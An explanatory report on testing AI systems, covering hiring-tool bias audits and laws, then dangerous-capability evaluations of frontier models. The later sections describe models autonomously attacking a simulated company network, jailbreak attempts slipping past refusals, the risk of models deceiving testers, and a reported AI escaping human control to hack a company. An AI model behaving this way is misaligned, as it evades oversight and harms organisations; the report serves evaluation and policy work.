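| Equal error rates | The share of suitable people rejected, and the share of unsuitable people passed | Protecting people from wrong decisions | Requires the truth about people the program rejected |
| Equal predictive value | The share of those passed who prove suitable | Checking that a pass means the same for everyone | Says nothing about suitable people rejected |
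| Calibration | The share who prove suitable at each score, so that a score of 70% means 70% in every group | Checking scores that people read as probabilities | A calibrated program can still reject nearly all of one group |

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so hiring records alone can't show how many suitable people the program turned away. Experts could estimate this by grading a sample of CVs without seeing the names or scores. A hospital can more easily count the cases its sepsis alert misses, because the sepsis usually becomes apparent later. This is one reason hiring audits rely on the impact ratio, while tests of medical AI rely on error rates.

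The recorded outcome can be biased too. If managers give women lower performance ratings for the same work, a program can predict those ratings equally well for both sexes and still repeat the managers' prejudice.

### Why the measures conflict

The base rate is the share of a group that is truly suitable or truly ill. When base rates differ between two groups, no realistic program can have the same error rates and the same predictive value for both. Chouldechova (2017) shows why with a mathematical identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of programs that predict reoffending.

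In a group of N applicants, the base rate p is the share who are suitable. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom the program rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those passed who are suitable.

- The program passes N × p × (1 − FNR) suitable people.
- It passes N × (1 − p) × FPR unsuitable people.
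- By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first equals (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a program that never passes an unsuitable person (PPV = 1) and one that rejects every suitable person (FNR = 1).

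Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 are suitable in group A and 200 in group B. The program passes 80% of the suitable people in both groups. The developer can then equalise either the predictive value or the false positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B, same predictive value | Group B, same error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people passed | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
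| Unsuitable people passed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Share of those passed who are suitable | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all applicants passed | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| Impact ratio against group A | | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Both versions fail the four-fifths rule. With equal error rates, half of the group B applicants who pass are unsuitable, and recruiters may start to distrust passes from that group. With equal predictive value, an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from group B.

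In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

The choice of measure depends on who is harmed by a mistake, so the identity alone can't settle it. For a program that helps decide who stays in jail, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because a false positive takes away someone's freedom. For the sepsis alert, the false negative rate matters most, because a missed patient may die.

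### Could the gap be chance?

A small employer's program passes 120 of 400 men and 45 of 200 women. A large employer's program passes 1,200 of 4,000 men and 540 of 2,000 women. The usual test divides the gap between the two selection rates by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. For the small employer, p is 165 ÷ 600, or 0.275, so z is 0.075 ÷ 0.0387, or about 1.94. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty if the program treated men and women alike.

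| | Small employer | Large employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men passed | 30% | 30% |
| Women passed | 22.5% | 27% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.94 | 2.41 |
| Significant at 5%? | No, just short | Yes |
| Plausible range for the true ratio (95%) | 0.56 to 1.01 | 0.83 to 0.98 |

The rule and the test give different results in both cases because the ratio measures how large the gap is, while z measures how hard it would be to explain by luck. The small employer may have a serious problem or none at all. Its ratio would have reached 0.80 if three more women had passed, and the gap would have been significant if one fewer had. The large employer almost certainly has a gap, but it is modest.

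The last row of the table is the most useful to report because it gives both the size of the gap and the uncertainty. A "not significant" result is a poor reason to close the small employer's case, and the sensible next step is to collect more applications.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The US uses seven categories for race and ethnicity, which make fourteen groups when combined with two sexes. Comparing the group with the highest selection rate to each of the others takes thirteen tests. If the program is fair and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gap looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. The tests are not quite independent, since they all use the same comparison group. An assessor who finds one significant gap among thirteen should check it on new data before acting on it, and a supplier shouldn't cite this arithmetic to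 dismiss a gap that reappears.

### Finding the cause, then fixing or justifying it

To find the cause of a gap, testers can first look for the stage where it appears. If women make up half of the applicants and half of those who meet the stated requirements, but only a third of those the program passes, the scoring is the likely source. Testers can then check which features most affect the score. A program that rewards unbroken employment will mark down people who took time off to raise children, who are more often women, so deleting the sex column from the data fixes very little.

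If the feature has no real bearing on the job, the developer can remove it, retrain the program and test it again on applicants who were not in the training data. Lowering the cut-off score for everyone may also help. US law bars employers from fixing the problem by using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

Some gaps are justified. A warehouse may need people who can lift 25 kilograms, and more men than women will pass a lifting test. Under US law, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a group has to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a program that scores CVs, the employer would need evidence that applicants with higher scores do better work. A supplier's statement that the program "predicts success" is not such evidence. An assessor should also ask whether another method would choose equally good employees with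 a smaller gap.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of a legal requirement to audit hiring software for bias. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer must audit the tool every year. The employer then posts a summary on its website, with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

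For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The law sets no limit on the gap, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the program. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the software supplier has no duties under the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

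The law's definition of a covered tool also gives employers a lot of discretion. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's decisions. One employer can therefore need an audit while another using the same program does not, because the second says that interviews count for slightly more than the program's output.

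Under New York City's AI hiring law, applicants can request another process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless some other law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Some summaries of the law suggest that applicants have more choice. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the request as a right to opt out.

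### What researchers found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students search for the audits as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found audit reports for 14 and notices for 12.

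These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may not use such software, may have decided the law doesn't apply to it, or may have hidden the report on its website. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates.

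Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have a motive to withhold poor results, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a discrimination case involving much more money.

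Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one was enough for it to be counted. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Some of the audits could not have found bias. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, which treats every group alike. The law allows such test data when there are too few real records. It also allows employers to pool their records with those of other users of the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group.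 An assessor who receives one of these reports should recalculate its ratios, which takes a few minutes.

### Enforcement, and the federal retreat

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

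The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect stronger enforcement. Stronger enforcement will be hard while the city relies on complaints, because applicants can rarely tell whether a program rejected them.

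The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more staff, a larger budget and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions.

Federal policy has moved away from the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the main job-discrimination law. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government removed references to them from its own hiring rules on 31 July, with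 limited effect on private employers. The EEOC then sent its proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The withdrawal would take effect in January 2027, according to a timetable in the National Law Review.

Employers would be unwise to stop calculating impact ratios. Courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, the statute still has its provision on unequal results, and New York's requirement doesn't depend on the federal guidelines. But the city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report in July. It voted to do so on 8 December, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city may now need to write its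 own list of categories.

### Small groups and missing records

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

An assessor can calculate how much missing data could change an impact ratio. Suppose that 500 more people applied to the large employer above without stating their sex. If all 500 were women whom the program rejected, the women's selection rate would be 540 ÷ 2,500, or 21.6%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. If all were women whom it passed, the ratio would rise to 1.39. Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits and found that, under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same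 mix of groups as the others, the share was lower but still high, at 28%.

New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people means little. But in a pool of 6,000 applicants, this allows an auditor to omit a group of 119. The omitted applicants are mainly Native American and Pacific Islander, the groups about whom least is known, and leaving them out means the audits add nothing to that knowledge. Publishing the counts with a wide range for the ratio, or combining several years of records, would be better.

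### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, religion and health, so an assessor may find it hard to hold such records. Article 10 of the AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the place and setting of use, so a CV program trained on applications in Stockholm may not meet the requirement if the provider sells it in Naples.

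The article names no fairness measure and sets no maximum gap, so the provider has to choose both and defend the choice.

The 2026 amendments moved the permission to use sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. A provider may use such data only where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must also:

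- limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- control and record who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner
- record why it needed the data

The amendments also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The same conditions apply to them, but Article 4a does not oblige them to test for bias. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, since far more companies may now hold such records. But an employer needs to record applicants' race to find out whether its program rejects people because of it.

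On its face, the ban on sharing stops a provider from sending the records to an outside auditor, so the auditor may have to write the analysis and watch the provider run it.

### What medicine learned from pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Dark skin absorbs more of the light, which can make the reading too high. Specialists cited in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* say the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago. A 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine compared oximeter readings with oxygen measured in blood samples. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

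All of these oximeters had been on sale for years with FDA clearance. Oximeters go through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one and so can't reveal a fault that both share. An overall average can also hide a difference between groups. If a device misses low oxygen in 3% of light-skinned patients and 12% of dark-skinned patients, and 90% of the people in the trial have light skin, the overall miss rate is 3.9%.

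In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that makers test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin colours. A study reported in Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters* searched clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some makers may have run tests that the summaries don't mention, so the share that tested could be higher, but a hospital choosing between devices would have had no way of knowing which ones had been tested.

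The FDA proposed stronger advice on testing pulse oximeters in January 2025. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that, as an incentive, the agency would give a 30-day review to makers that update only the label of an unchanged device and provide clinical data showing that it works comparably across skin colours.

Medicine has a great advantage over hiring here because a blood sample gives the right answer for every patient. An assessor can test the sepsis alert in the same way, by comparing the share of septic patients it misses in each group. The oximeter's history is also a reason to check the alert's input data. If the alert uses oximeter readings, it may miss more dark-skinned patients even if its developers made no mistakes in building the model.

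### Language models that screen applicants

Many employers now use general language models to read CVs, and researchers usually test these models with pairs of applications. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests ChatGPT on CVs that are identical except for a man's or woman's name. Because only the name differs, researchers don't need demographic records or knowledge of who would do the job well. The method will miss bias that works through other details, such as a career break, so it can't replace a comparison of real applicants.

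*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied this method to fourteen models, with more than 24,000 pairs for each. The direction of the bias changed between generations. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and OpenAI's 2026 generation showed no racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither sex.

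These gaps are small, but they matter more when the employer is more selective. A gap of 2.12 percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.93 if the model passes 30% of the favoured group, but 0.58 if it passes only 5%.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording led some models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit led some to mark them down. The researchers explicitly labelled each candidate's group, which real CVs seldom do, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Still, an employer can't rely on a supplier's test that used a different model version or different advertisements, and should repeat the test with its own.

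An assessor should measure accuracy as well as bias. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a specialised hiring model on both.

### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Leaving the final decision to a recruiter may not correct an AI system's bias, although suppliers often point to this safeguard when a test result is bad. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the best experiment on this, asked 528 people to choose between candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without its advice, or with advice that favoured no race, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not deciding about real jobs, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may take more care.

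Recruiters also can't restore the women whom the program wrongly rejected unless they read the rejected CVs. If the small employer's program passes 30% of men and 22.5% of women, and recruiters treat everyone on the shortlist alike, the final ratio of women's to men's selection rates is still 0.75.

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. An on-screen warning is easy to add, and an employer can test whether it works by giving recruiters the same CVs with and without the program's scores. The employer can deliberately give some strong candidates low scores and count how many the recruiters shortlist anyway.

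## Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities

A bias test starts from a known job, such as ranking applicants, but a general-purpose model can be used for many jobs. Testers therefore look at what the model can do, regardless of who is using it, and concentrate on a few abilities that could cause very large harm.

A safety evaluation may measure an ability, a tendency or a safeguard. A model that can write software to break into a bank has a dangerous ability, and if it sometimes writes such software unasked, it has a dangerous tendency. Its safeguards determine whether it refuses a criminal's request. Developers can change safeguards quickly and criminals sometimes get around them, so testers usually measure ability with the safeguards switched off.

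### From a feared harm to a test

Testers begin by writing down how the harm would happen. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It has to get into the network, take over more machines, reach the patient records and lock them. The gang has money but few skilled people, so lack of skill is its main obstacle. A model that only writes convincing emails adds little, because the gang can already do that. Testers should test for the ability to move from one machine to the next without help, because a model that can do this could replace the experts the gang lacks.

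The next step is to set a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add protection or hold the model back. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. "Many", "hardened" and "new" are open to interpretation, so an assessor should ask how the developer interpreted them before it saw any results.

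Nobody can let a model loose on a real hospital, so testers build tasks that stand in for the harm.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions on laboratory methods | What the model knows, cheaply | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
| Finding the flaw in one program | A single skill | Whether the model can link many steps |
| Taking over a simulated network | Whether the model can carry out a long attack alone | Real users and defenders |
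| A trial in which people work with and without the model | How much the model helps them | More skilled users and later models |

The tests lower in the table measure something closer to the actual harm, but they are slower and more expensive, so developers commonly use question sets to decide which abilities need further testing. A low score on an easy question set is fairly reassuring, while a high score mostly means that the harder tests are necessary.

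### Eliciting the model's best performance

When a model fails a task, either it can't do the task or the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation. They may reword the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code editor, let it work for longer, or train it further on similar tasks.

The number of attempts also affects test results. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes five has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once. A developer that reported only a single failed attempt would have badly understated what the model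 could do.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities depends on the attacker in the scenario, because a government might retrain the model but a lone amateur won't. The assessor should also check whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If a model solves 10% of tasks with a small computing budget, 20% with ten times as much and 30% with a hundred times as much, 30% is not its limit.

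### Testing the safeguards separately

Once testers know what the model can do, they switch the safeguards on and try to defeat them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still got through. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

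Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once will probably work again and one that fails may keep failing. The company can also notice and block an account that keeps trying, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Testers therefore can't tell much about the whole system's protection from a refusal rate until they have also tried to get past the monitoring. The rate also covers only the tricks they tested, and attackers will invent new ones.

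Each version a developer releases needs its own test. OpenAI offers approved security workers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less, so the public version's results don't apply to it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether, so the risk assessment has to rely on the ability test.

### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a government body, published Zero Energy, its hardest test of this kind. The test simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this type contained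 a weak route that the testers had planted. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had none, so the models had to find a route its builders hadn't intended.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |

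The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) carefully describes the test conditions. The safeguards were off. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

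The error matters for the hospital scenario because the result is strong evidence that these models can move through a well-protected network once they are inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the models separately from inside and outside the network.

The model took five hours to pass a test that people had spent five months building. Some press coverage treated these as times for the same task. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

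The institute also kept internet access switched off. Containment is part of the tester's job, because a model that can pass such a test might do damage outside it. ABC News reported in July that, according to OpenAI, an AI system had escaped human control and hacked another company (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

The last step is to compare the result with the threshold. The institute says its findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, may seem less alarming. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the "Elite" ones.

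The results don't contradict each other, because a model can meet the threshold in two ways. Irregular's challenges mainly test whether it can find unknown flaws in real systems, and the British network mainly tests whether it can carry out a whole attack. Even so, one small simulated network with an accidental head start is weak evidence for a claim about "hardened targets" in general. The Critical rating still seems right. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that level of ability, and it is sensible to assume the model has reached that level when underestimating it would do far more harm than overestimating it.

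### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A network test measures what a model can do alone, but for biological weapons the more common worry is that a model might teach an unskilled person to do laboratory work that now takes years of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in much the same way a drug company would test a drug.

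The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

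The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant |

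The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

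The main result can't establish that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it. If a developer set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, this trial couldn't show that the models were below it.

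The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person would. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to order, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

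Other parts of the design made the work easier than it would be in real life. The laboratory was already equipped, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. The models are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Tests done on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. That figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI, at just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is still a big effect. The exception was a set of long written virology questions, on which the two groups scored about the same.

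The gap most likely exists because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Drug developers see a similar gap, since most drugs that look promising in early tests fail in patients. An assessor who has only question scores for biology should treat them as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of how many people could now make a virus. But a single trial of 2025 models doesn't justify ignoring high scores in 2026.

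### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the fullest written procedure for this testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but the Code covers testing in far more detail. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

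The chapter singles out four kinds of risk, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, lists:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each systemic risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur. It then analyses the risk with model evaluations and other information, and judges the result against a limit it has set itself.

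The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the appendix on elicitation as requiring developers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. Their effort must match both what potential attackers could manage and how the developers expect people to use the model. They must also guard against the model deceiving its testers. European Commission text in the preamble allows a simpler method only if that method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

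Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute notes that these evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The exception for unavailable evaluators could easily become a loophole. A company that starts looking a week before launch will find that most good evaluators are busy. An assessor should ask when the search began and whom the company approached.

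Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission a Safety and Security Model Report, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks found, the measures taken against them, the model's behaviour and the outside evaluations, and the developer must update it as risks change.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has to obey the AI Act, but it must show its compliance another way.

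*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) sets out the timetable for enforcement. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models that were already on sale when the duties began. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

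### China's question banks and pass marks

China's technical standard for generative AI services takes almost the opposite approach and sets numerical criteria. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, mainly covers services offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities. It lists 31 safety risks, including content against "socialist core values", discrimination, violations of other people's rights and, for services such as medical advice, inaccurate answers.

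| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | 90% by each method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider must update the question banks at least once a month. It must also check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and 96% of those items must be acceptable.

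Other regimes could usefully copy the third row of the table. A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on the first two rows, but it would fail the standard because of the third.

Two assessors who follow this standard should reach similar answers, which the EU Code can't guarantee. But the 90% pass mark is an average, so it can hide poor results on individual risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a given risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail every question on four of the 31 risks, about 100 in all, and still pass.

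The list also measures a service's output more than a model's abilities. It has no separate category for building weapons or breaking into networks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy would hardly affect its score. A company that sells in both places needs both kinds of test.

### How tests mislead

Under the Chinese standard, a model may also be tested on questions it was trained on, a common problem with question banks. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, which is sensible during development. But the rules for the assessment bank don't require it to be separate from the training questions, and a model can learn to handle particular questions without becoming any safer on others. Updating the bank every month helps only if the new questions are really different. An assessor can check whether a model has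 learned only the bank's questions by writing fifty new ones on the same subjects and seeing whether the score drops.

Published tests have the same weakness even when nobody means to cheat, because developers train models on text from the internet and the answers may be in it. If they are, the model looks more capable than it is on a test of a dangerous ability and, more seriously, safer than it is on a test of a safeguard.

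Small changes in wording can also change a score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that changing only the formatting of the instructions shifted one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Current models are probably less sensitive, but a service that passes the Chinese test with 905 acceptable answers out of 1,000 would fail if a slight rewording spoiled six of them. Testers should put each question in several ways and report the range of scores.

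Weak elicitation is harder to detect from a report, because a failure looks the same whatever caused it. The AI Security Institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions, so its score of zero applies only to the conditions tested. The institute likewise calls its results for the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling".

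Outside testers often have little time. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November and launched it at about the same time, and the institute's findings came out two weeks later. The median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took almost 43 hours, so a tester who finds a fault in the setup barely has time in four days to fix it and start again, and a model that needed five days would have looked incapable. The institute tested a pre-release version, so an assessor should also ask what changed between that version and the one on sale.

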